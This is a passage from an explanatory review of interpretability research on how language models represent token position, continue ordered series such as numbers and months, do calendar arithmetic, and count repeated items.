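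These comparisons show that the network as a whole tracked distance, but not that it relied on the cell that looked like a line counter, because the researchers didn't remove that cell and measure the loss on newlines. The researchers also chose the cells for being readable, so the examples don't show how common such cells are. Using *LSTMVis*, a tool for searching the hidden states of recurrent networks, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found that a single state rarely had a clear meaning in text and biological data. Quotes, brackets and commas were among the few exceptions. In an artificial language of nested brackets, several states switched on together at the fourth level of nesting.

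Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, found neurons that track position without selecting for neurons that were easy to interpret. They trained 18 LSTM translation models on different languages and different parts of a corpus of United Nations documents. They then ranked each model's neurons by how closely their activations matched those of some neuron in another model, on the theory that separately trained models will learn the same important properties. In an English–Spanish model, the word's position in the sentence accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the top neuron and 88 percent in the next. Under a stricter ranking, which required a good match in every other model, eight of the top ten neurons mainly tracked position.

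When the researchers compared each neuron with a combination of all the neurons in another model, more of the top-ranked neurons were ones that identify the current word. They conclude that information about the word is often spread over many neurons, while position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent. This supports the earlier suggestion that position might share neurons with other properties less than most properties do, at least in these networks. Information about brackets and quotation marks was also fairly localised. In most of the models, one neuron was much better than any other at indicating whether a word was inside them.

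When Bau and colleagues set the top 50 of 500 neurons to zero, the translation score fell by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only 2 or 3 points. The top 50 included neurons for words as well as for position, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing position.

### Position neurons in transformers

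Voita and colleagues came across neurons that track position in transformers while studying neurons that never fire. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70 percent of neurons stayed at zero over 20 million tokens of varied text. Among the neurons that did fire, they noticed some that fired only at the first few tokens of a text, whatever its topic. They then searched systematically for neurons whose firing depends on position.

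Their screen uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a token's position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires there. Let fr(pos) be the share of texts in which the neuron fires at a given position, fr its firing rate over all positions, and T the number of positions, here 2,048. Then

I = (1/T) Σ [ fr(pos) · log( fr(pos) / fr ) + (1 − fr(pos)) · log( (1 − fr(pos)) / (1 − fr) ) ]

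where the sum runs over all positions. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if I was above 0.05.

A neuron that always fires in the first half of the context and never in the second has an overall firing rate of 0.5. At each position in the first half, the bracket equals 1 · log(1/0.5), which is 0.69 with natural logarithms. In the second half, the other term gives the same value, so I is 0.69 nats, the maximum for an on-or-off neuron. A neuron that fires 60 percent of the time in the first half and 40 percent in the second also has an overall rate of 0.5. Its bracket is 0.6 · log(1.2) + 0.4 · log(0.8), or 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.02, so it fails the test. With base-2 logarithms, the values would be 1 and 0.03 bits, and the result would be the same.

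The table adds three more cases, worked out from the same formula.

| When the neuron fires | Mutual information (nats) | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the first half, never in the second | 0.69 | yes |
| 66% of the time in the first half, 34% in the second | 0.052 | yes, just |
| 60% of the time in the first half, 40% in the second | 0.02 | no |
| Only at the first ten tokens, and always there | 0.03 | no |
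| Everywhere, with an activation that rises steadily | 0 | no |

The last two rows show that the screen misses some neurons that track position perfectly. A neuron that fires only at the first ten tokens resembles the neurons that prompted the search, but it fails the test because it is off so often that knowing the position removes little uncertainty about whether it fires. A neuron that is always on but grows stronger at later positions scores zero, because the formula includes only whether a neuron fires. The screen would also miss a neuron that counts characters within a line, since lines begin at different token positions in different texts. The number of neurons it finds is therefore a minimum.

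A neuron could also score high for reasons other than position. If every text in the sample began with a title, a neuron that detects titles would appear to detect early positions. Voita and colleagues guarded against this by using encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and program code. The clearest position neurons fired in the same pattern in all three.

Some of these neurons fired on one side of a boundary and stayed silent on the other. Others, called oscillatory neurons, switched on and off several times over the 2,048 positions. One such neuron leaves a token's position ambiguous, but several together can narrow it down. Suppose neuron A fires at positions 1 to 1,024 and neuron B at 513 to 1,536. Then only A is on in the first quarter of the text, both are on in the second, only B is on in the third, and neither is on in the last. The second layer of the smallest OPT model, with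 125 million parameters, has ten strongly oscillatory neurons that work this way. Their firing ranges have similar shapes, each shifted relative to the next, and together they cover all positions with no redundant neurons.

Strong position neurons were also unexpected because they ignore the text, and the vectors they add to the residual stream don't seem to correspond to any meaningful set of next tokens. This conflicts with a widely held view of MLP layers, in which each neuron recognises a pattern in the text and makes certain next tokens more likely. Later layers presumably use these vectors, but Voita and colleagues recorded when the neurons fire and did not test what happens without the neurons.

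### Model size, training time and missing position encodings

Oscillatory neurons are the most common type of position neuron in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models have none. Their position neurons have broader patterns, such as staying silent throughout one long stretch of positions. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models rely less on exact position and more on something meaningful. Larger models may instead represent position just as precisely but spread it over many neurons, each of which would fail the test. A probe trained to predict position from the whole residual stream could help decide between these explanations.

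The number of position neurons also rises and falls twice with depth, first within roughly the first third of the layers and then over the rest. The researchers suggest that early layers use position to detect short local patterns and later layers use it to work with longer stretches of text.

To study the effect of training time, they trained the 125-million-parameter model themselves on a smaller dataset. After 50,000 and 150,000 batches, it had strong position neurons but no oscillatory ones. Oscillatory neurons appeared only in the version trained for 300,000 batches. A researcher who had inspected only the earlier versions would have concluded that the model represented position coarsely.

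Voita and colleagues also trained the same model without position encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token stands. It still developed strong position neurons, though no oscillatory ones, so it must have derived position from the tokens. It may have done so through the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head attends equally to everything available, the first token gets a weight of 1/10 at position 10 and 1/1,000 at position 1,000, so the first token's share of the head's output indicates the current position. This signal distinguishes early positions well but late ones poorly, since 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 are almost equal. That would fit their finding that the neurons separated early positions from late ones but didn't mark out narrow ranges. However, they didn't trace where the neurons' input came from.

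### Neurons that recur when training is repeated

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across five training runs of GPT-2. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neurons will match well by chance, so they repeated the search after replacing the candidates in each layer with random mixtures of that layer's neurons, and subtracted this second average from the first. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

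In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the threshold for universality, just over 1 percent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and they can't say whether the higher share in GPT-2 small means universal neurons become rarer as models grow.

Gurnee and colleagues used the mutual-information method to find universal neurons that track position, and most of these are in the first three layers. Their activation patterns vary, as in the OPT models, and some rise and fall repeatedly along the text. The same neurons appear in models trained from different initial weights, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. However, the five models had the same design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that other kinds of model would learn these neurons.

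The researchers first noticed one previous-token neuron, which fired almost exactly when the token before the current one contained a comma. They already had several hundred automatic tests, each measuring the share of variation in a neuron's activation explained by a property of the current token. To look for more previous-token neurons, they reran the tests that concern the token itself with every label shifted one token later. They found many more, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

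A previous-token neuron responds to which token came just before the current one, regardless of absolute position. An MLP has no access to other tokens, so an attention head must first copy that information forward. This may be why these neurons appear in later layers than the position neurons. The previous-token heads in induction circuits do this kind of copying. Gurnee and colleagues point out that redundant paths complicate ablation. If a model has several ways to track the previous token, removing one may do little harm even if the model normally uses it.

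### The helix in GPT-2's position vectors

Position neurons in GPT-2 may seem redundant, because the model already receives each token's position as input. It has a learned table with one vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and the residual stream starts as the sum of the token's vector and the position's vector. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for about 90 percent of the variation among GPT-2 small's position vectors. In those dimensions, the positions lie in order along a helix, like points on a coiled spring. An engineer might instead have used a single number that counts up from zero and left the other 767 numbers for the token. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models he examined had a clear helix, and the exception was the largest, GPT-2 XL.

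This shape helps to explain the waves in the neurons. On an ideal helix, position t has coordinates (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, vt). A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and any weighted sum of these three coordinates has the form

A cos(ωt + φ) + Bt

which is a wave plus a steady slope. GPT-2 small's helix makes about two turns over the 1,024 positions, or one every 512 tokens. If a neuron responds only to the wave and switches on when it is above zero, it will be on for 256 tokens, off for 256, and so on. A neuron with a different φ will have the same pattern shifted along the text. OPT models also learn a table of position vectors, but Yedidia examined only GPT-2, so one can't assume that the ten neurons in the OPT model read a helix.

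It is less clear why the table forms a helix, and Yedidia left the question open. Readers of his post suggested that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. Going back N positions on a helix always means turning by the same angle and sliding by the same amount, so one head could use the same weights throughout the text. A straight line has this property too, but it may work less well because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If position were a distance along a line through the origin, the vectors for positions 500 and 1,000 would point in the same direction and differ only in length, and rescaling would remove much of that difference. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2*, found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens and argues that this stability helps the model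 handle rescaling.

The same structure appears in sparse dictionaries. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied a dictionary of 24,576 features trained on the starting vectors of GPT-2 small. Only about 50 of the features tracked position, and these were almost entirely separate from the features for tokens. The first few positions had their own features, while later features each covered a range of positions. Chughtai and Lau attribute this sharing to the dictionary's training objective, which discourages near-duplicate features for neighbouring positions.

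Before the dictionary sets negative values to zero, each of these features follows a wave that rises above zero only once in the first 128 positions. The dictionary was trained only on texts of that length, and on longer texts the position features fired again at the wrong positions. Token features also misfired. For example, one that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fired on the fragment "leep" late in a text. Anyone reading a feature's strongest passages should therefore check that they aren't longer than the texts used to train the dictionary.

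*Dataset sensitivity in feature matching* found that, in dictionaries trained on each layer of GPT-2 small, the average feature activation went through about two cycles over the 1,024 positions, matching the two turns of the helix. Zeroing or shuffling the position vectors removed the pattern, which is causal evidence that it depends on them. In layers 1 to 3, the average went through four cycles. This would happen if some features fired at the peaks of the wave and others at its troughs, since the average would then rise twice per cycle. The paper suggests a link with the position neurons in the early layers but calls it speculative.

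### What carries over to models with rotary encodings

Most current language models have no table of position vectors. Many use rotary encodings, which act inside the attention heads and add nothing to the residual stream. Before a head compares the query at position m with the key at position n, it rotates the query by an angle mθ and the key by nθ. The match then depends on the vectors' original directions and on the difference between the angles, (m − n)θ. A head therefore compares tokens 12 and 10 in the same way as tokens 1,012 and 1,010. Each head divides its vectors into many pairs of numbers and rotates each pair using a different θ.

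The helix is a property of GPT-2's table of position embeddings, so a model without such a table can't have it in that form. Its neurons also can't get waves from the table as GPT-2's do. Chughtai and Lau note that dictionaries trained on Pythia, which uses rotary encodings, don't seem to break down on longer texts as the GPT-2 dictionary did.

Neurons for broad ranges of position could still form, because the OPT-style model without position encodings developed them with even less information about position. Gibson expects any position signals that emerge inside newer models to be under the same pressure to keep a stable length. There is little reason to expect groups of oscillatory neurons in a large rotary model, because they were missing both from the model without encodings and from the largest OPT models, which did have a table of position encodings. Running the mutual-information screen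 on such a model would test this directly.

The case for previous-token neurons is stronger. Rotary encodings give attention heads direct access to relative distance, so a head can copy information forward from the previous token, which is all such a neuron needs. Position within a line doesn't depend on the encoding in the same way, because the position-embedding table and the rotations both count tokens, not characters.

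## How does a model continue a numbered list or another ordered series?

A position neuron can indicate a token's position in a text, but to continue "7, 8, 9," a model also needs the next item in the series. If that item has already appeared in the text, the model can copy it. Otherwise, the model has to produce it from an order it learned in training.

### Copying an old sequence and extending a new one

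If a text gives a door code as 7 3 9 4 and later starts it again with 7 3 9, an induction head can copy the 4 that followed the first 9. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) describes the repetition of list items as one of the known roles of induction heads.

If 9 has appeared twice, followed once by 4 and once by 6, an induction head can't select the right continuation by matching 9 alone. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a head that helps by carrying forward information about several preceding tokens. When the researchers removed it, a later induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier matches, but it could hardly distinguish those from the right context.

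A model can't continue "7, 8, 9," by copying if the text contains no 10. In a document with several lists, copying can be hard to distinguish from counting, because when a second list reaches 3, both predict 4. The gradient clustering described earlier left out most predictions that copying could explain, so its group of number sequences probably reflects more than copying.

### Heads that output the next member

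Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "7" into "8". Their test ignores where a head attends in a real text. It assumes that the head attends to a single token t and computes what the head would then make more likely:

scores = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E t)

W_E maps the token to a vector, and MLP₀, the model's first MLP layer, processes it. The head's OV matrix, W_OV, then transforms the result, and W_U converts it into token scores. For "Monday", the head passed if "Tuesday" scored highest among the seven days.

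The test covers eight sets of tokens: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ranks from "first" to "tenth", the letters, and the days and months, both in full and abbreviated. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens. Numbers make up 200 of the 294 basic tokens, so a head could meet this definition without handling any other series.

The output matrix could do its work economically if each token's vector were a sum of two parts, one for the series and one for the place in it:

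vector("February") ≈ month + second place

The matrix would then only need to change second place to third and keep the month part, and the same change would turn "second" into "third". To test this, Gould and colleagues trained two projections to separate a token's place from its series, then combined the place from one token with the series from another. On pairs held out of training, the combined vector always decoded to the right token. The method also worked on most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, but it failed on I, V and X, which are also letters. When they fed the combined vectors to the successor head, however, the output was right for 90 percent of the held-out pairs but only 12.5 percent of the Roman numerals. The head must therefore depend on something that the two projections did not separate cleanly.

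The head adds something that the earlier layers lack. Gould and colleagues used a trained decoder to read predictions directly from the residual stream after the first MLP, and it gave the correct successor less than 1 percent of the time. It mostly completed common word pairs, such as "first time" and "Sunday morning".

Successor heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but no head in GPT-2 Large passed the test. In Pythia-1.4B, which the researchers studied most closely, one head scored eight times as high as the next best. Where these heads attend may also vary across model families, according to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which compared three.

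### Features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary of 512 features on the vectors that enter the successor head. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature. On average, 58.5 percent of the numbers ending in a given digit had the same most important feature. When the researchers gave the head only the feature for 3, it raised the scores of numbers ending in 4.

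These features could have been artifacts of the dictionary, so the researchers also trained a linear probe to read the last digit of numerals. Its directions were similar to the dictionary's. The probe also gave the right position in the series, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens that aren't Arabic numerals. "Twelve", for example, counts as 2. The eight failures included January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

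They could also edit a token's place in its series. After they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head's top output was "eighth", as if the input had been "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edits worked in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 percent for months. Edits to a smaller digit often failed. When they changed the 5 in 35 to a 3, for instance, the head ranked a number in the forties above one in the thirties. The head generally ranks tokens that come after its input in the series above those that come before it, and the last-digit features don't account for this.

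Last digits can't be the whole mechanism, because the 9 in 39 determines that the next number ends in 0, but not that it is 40 rather than 50. The edits also failed for days and letters, so these features do not explain how the head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday".

### Successor heads in ordinary text

The researchers tested the head on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They replaced the head's direct contribution to each prediction with its average and measured how much the loss rose. Predicting successors, such as 15 after "14- and", accounted for about 38 percent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and to predict numbers larger than an earlier one. An attention head, like a neuron, can therefore be polysemantic, meaning that it has several distinct functions.

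That experiment shows that the head often helps by predicting successors, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the head for lists. Gould and colleagues therefore collected 64 passages in which the next token continued a numbered list. Some lists used brackets, footnote marks or Roman numerals, and the items could be whole sentences. In all 64 passages, removing this head's direct contribution lowered the correct token's score more than removing any other head's did. This is strong evidence that the head matters for lists, at least in Pythia-1.4B. But the comparison covered only attention heads, so an MLP could contribute more.

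### One circuit for numerals, number words and months

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied the whole model instead of a single head. They gave GPT-2 small prompts that described, for example, people born in February, March and April, and the model had to give the next person's birth month. Other prompts kept the same wording but replaced the months with numerals or number words. They measured how much higher the model scored the correct token, "May", than the last member of the series, "April".

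They removed one component at a time, replacing its output with its average output on prompts whose members were out of order. If the model kept at least 80 percent of its original margin, they left the component out. The remaining components formed a circuit for each of the three series. The circuits shared some heads, and the table shows how much of the margin the model lost without three of them. In a name such as 9.1, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

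| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members that are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Brings information about the members to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Evidence for the role of head 4.4 comes from prompts that mixed months in order with numerals in random order. In this head, the months attended to one another, but the numerals did not. An earlier head, 1.5, linked items of the same type whether or not they were in order.

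Lan and colleagues tested head 9.1 with a looser version of the successor test, which the head passed if the next member was among its five highest-scoring outputs. The head scored 90.63 percent on number words, compared with an average of 2.97 percent for all heads in the model, and 87.37 percent on numerals.

When given a month, head 9.1 doesn't seem to output the next month. However, it is the only head that outputs the next rank, such as "third" for "February", and it did so for 31.25 percent of the month tokens. Removing the head still reduced the margin on months by 43 percent, so one guess is that a later component converts the rank into a month. The MLP in the same layer is a candidate, since it comes immediately after the head. In most prompts, the correct answer became the model's top prediction only after this MLP, and removing it reduced the margin by more than 90 percent. Lan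 and colleagues suspect that the MLP is mainly responsible for finding the next member and that head 9.1 may just strengthen the result or act as a backup.

The circuits are not interchangeable. With only the components of the numerals circuit active, the model had 48 percent of its usual margin on number words and 114 percent on months. The margin can exceed 100 percent because some of the inactive components normally lower it.

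In Llama-2-7B, the researchers found heads with similar roles, including a successor head. When they set the heads of the model's months circuit to zero and asked it to list the months, it wrote "1. January 2. February 2. February 3. March 3. April". Removing the heads of any one sequence circuit also ruined at least 92 percent of two-digit additions and subtractions, while removing 100 random heads ruined 20 to 33 percent. This suggests that continuing a series and doing arithmetic share some components, but each circuit includes 80 to 90 heads, so the experiment doesn't show which heads the two tasks share.

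### Neurons that respond to the last digit

Base-10 patterns also appear in single neurons. Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, studied how a six-layer relative of GPT-2 continues runs of 30 consecutive numbers. The full model predicted the next number with 99.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy was still 86 percent when only the MLP layers and six attention heads responded to the actual sequence and the other heads' outputs were taken from a different run of numbers.

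Teplica then removed neurons one at a time and inspected the most important 0.5%. In about a third of these, activation depended mostly on the number's last digit. Neuron 413 in layer 1, for example, activates much more strongly on numbers ending in 1. In another third, activation varied slowly with the number's size, and one of these neurons was active mostly below 30 and between 90 and 140. The two kinds complement each other. If neuron 413 and this second neuron are both active, the number is probably 1, 11, 21, 91, 101, 111, 121 or 131, and a few more neurons could identify it exactly.

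Some neurons had other periods, including 2 and 5. Removing one period-5 neuron in layer 4 alone lowered the probability of the correct number by several percentage points. The last-digit neurons fit what Gould and colleagues found in the first MLP of Pythia-1.4B, where 10 was the most common period among the 16 neurons that mattered most for succession.

### Circles for days and months

Days and months have no last digit, and they start again after the final member. A circle suits them better than a line. If the days are numbered from 1 to 7, day d can have the coordinates

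(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

which place Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without looking for days or months in particular. Since a circle needs two dimensions, a sparse dictionary tends to cover it with several features that point in similar directions. The researchers grouped features by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups were circles of days, months and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order.

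A circle would also be useful for arithmetic. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) summarises earlier work on a small transformer that researchers trained only to add numbers and take the remainder, as on a clock. The transformer learned the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as an angle and adds by rotation. A full turn returns to the same place, so taking the remainder needs no extra step.

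Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Four months from January is" to test whether larger models use their circles. Mistral 7B answered 125 of 144 month questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143. They then moved the starting month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

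The experiment shows that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating around it. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly.

A circle can also arise for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from how often two months occur near each other in text, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Because of this, the main patterns in a table of these values, with one entry for each pair of months, are pairs of sine and cosine waves around the year. Word vectors that capture the strongest pair place the months on a circle. The researchers found the predicted shape in both simple word embeddings and large language models. In word embeddings of moderate size, it persisted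 even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also reports ordered circles in simple autoencoders trained on text.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama-3.1-8B has seven separate states for the days, arranged in a circle, which is all that a series of seven names requires. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they moved Wednesday's point halfway to a neighbouring day, the model's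 prediction of a train's departure time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

### Five months after October, worked out twice

The rotation account and a newer account based on ordinary addition reach the same answer to "What month is five months after October?" through different calculations. In the rotation account, the months are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, with January at 30 degrees.

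| Step | Rotation around the circle | Base-10 addition |
|---|---|---|
| October | 300° | 10 |
| Five months | a turn of 150° | 5 |
| Combined | 450°, which is the same as 90° | 15 |
| Answer | 90° is March | 15 corresponds to March |

For "five months after October", addition first produces 15 (10 + 5) and then needs another step to turn that into a month. Rotation goes straight to March's position without ever representing 15, so it gives the same result for "five months before August".

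Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum. They first found that the model combines the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They could recover the circle at the token for the starting month, but at the last token no reliable circle for the answer appeared until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already done the addition.

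The clearest evidence comes from patching between different kinds of prompt. When the researchers moved the part of the activation that carries the answer to "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. They also patched in the other direction, from month questions into plain addition. A month question can lead to March through a sum of either 15 or 3, and the expected output was whichever sum the original question used. The model distinguished these cases. It produced the expected sum in over 60 percent of the tests, counting an unusual error in which the output was exactly 100 too large, and it never produced a month.

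The model answered 82 percent of month questions correctly when the offset was at most 12, and most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the year. Rotation would work equally well for those questions. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of tests. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

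### How 28 neurons add

Circles are still involved, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a sum n by its angle on several circles at once:

angle on the circle with period T = 360° × n/T, for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

For the sum 15, the circle with period 10 gives 180 degrees, which is also the angle for 5 and 25. The circle with period 20 gives 270 degrees, which rules out 5 and 25 but not 35. Larger periods separate the remaining candidates. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that such periods are natural for decimal arithmetic because the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit.

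Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's MLP, do most of this computation. They form one group for each period. The neurons in each group write vectors whose sum points to the correct angle. The two neurons for period 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, some probability moves from the correct answer to its neighbours.

When the researchers set all 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they instead removed all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86 percent. The model used the same 28 neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers could also change the answers to those questions using probes trained on plain addition, but they had to make the change ten times stronger than the original signal. This suggests that the model also relies on information that the probes miss.

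These results call for revising the conclusion that Engels and colleagues drew from their circles more than their experimental findings. Moving October to another point on its circle should change the answer under either account, because the model has to know the starting month before converting it to a number. Lan and colleagues had speculated that Llama-2-7B might turn months into numbers, add them and translate the sum back.

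Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 15 into March, however. They also studied only one model, and others may add differently. *Rethinking Evaluation* reports that in a smaller, one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a probe could recover the last digit of each number being added but could barely recover the last digit of the sum. The prompts in *Arithmetic in the Wild* state how many steps to take, whereas continuing "October, November," involves an unstated step of one. The experiments don't show whether the same 28 neurons or a successor head handles that step.

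## Does a model keep count of items and remember their order?

Unlike a numbered list, most text doesn't state the position of each item. The text "apple apple apple" doesn't include the number three, and "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." doesn't label Bob's fact as the second. A model has to compute any count or position it uses and store it in its activations.

### How far models can count

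In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Models lose count abruptly. Claude Fable 5, for example, made only isolated errors up to 317 items and then lost count within a narrow range of lengths.

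Many of the wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the off-by-100 errors about as often when it had to write the number in words, so writing the number in digits doesn't cause them.

One model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did, whereas a general item counter would do equally well with any symbol. Across 16 models and 11 such formats, however, differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variation in counting capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the format alone accounted for 6 percent.

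### Reading and moving a running count

Dai and Fan then looked for the count inside six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt could read it at all four depths they tested. The probe's rounded output was exactly right 69 to 96 percent of the time in early layers, but accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. On strings longer than a model's capacity, the early readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell.

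In a string of identical items, the count rises with the length of the text, so a probe could predict the count from the token's position alone. To rule this out, the researchers also used sequences that mixed the target item with others. Probes recovered both the count and the total length, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the models represent more than length. However, the models answered only 10 to 48 percent of questions about the mixed sequences correctly, at counts they handled easily in uniform strings.

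Moving the last token's activation along the count direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at every item position, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item's worth of shift. In those three, the count seems to build up across the item positions and pass from there to the last token partway through the network.

The researchers got more direct evidence by replacing the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a string of a different length. They left the text unchanged and let the string continue. If the transplanted activations came from a string of 30 items and five more items followed, a model using the transplanted count should answer 35. The answer matched this kind of prediction exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

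### Counts that are present but unused

A probe and the model's output matrix both take weighted sums of the residual stream, but with different weights. Suppose the stream contains the count n as n · d, where d is some direction. This adds n(d · u) to the score of a number token with output vector u. If d is perpendicular to the output vectors of all the number tokens, the count adds nothing to their scores. A probe that reads along d can still distinguish a count of 7 from a count of 8, even though the model's answer doesn't depend on the count. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar gap in video language models, where a probe on the final state recovers the number of repeated actions much better than the model's answers, which cluster on a few numbers.

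Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found count directions that were almost perpendicular to the output vectors for digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so training never lined up the count directions with the digit vectors. Retraining only the nine digit vectors of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among nine digits, but accuracy fell from 7.2 percent to zero when it could write freely. A small adjustment to the attention weights raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1 percent. The output vectors are therefore only part of the problem, and the count also has to reach the last token in a usable form.

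In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested five models on a prompt that contained "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Probes could read the count in all five, but only two models gave the right answer. Venkatesh also identified a component that produces the wrong answer.

| Model | Answer (correct: 10) | Layer whose MLP settles the wrong answer |
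|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 26, after a first attempt at 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | none |

To find these layers, Venkatesh applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the network (the logit lens) and noted which number scored highest. In Llama-3.2-1B, 12 scored highest before layer 14 and after that layer's attention step, but 8 overtook it after the MLP and stayed highest from then on. In all three failing models, the MLP that settles the answer lies 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network.

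In these measurements, this MLP replaced one wrong provisional answer with another, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting the correct count. Before layer 14, the leading number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so it wasn't a correct answer. The count also remained in the stream, where the probe still accounted for 99.7 percent of its variance at that layer, but it didn't determine the result.

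The ablation results fit this reading. With the layer-14 MLP set to zero, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the layer-26 MLP's output with an average changed the answer for ten words from 14 to 11, closer but still wrong. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars gave the right answer in that model, but not in Llama-3.2-1B. The probes used only 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15, and the count and the length of the text again rise together in these prompts.

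### Different models, different mistakes

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) had seven chat models count the items in the same 1,300 lists, which ranged from 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5 percent of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to give even answers for odd-length lists. OLMo 2 32B gave a few mid-sized numbers too often, and when Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low. These patterns don't hold across whole model families. The smaller Gemma 2 9B instead gave one mid-sized number for longer lists.

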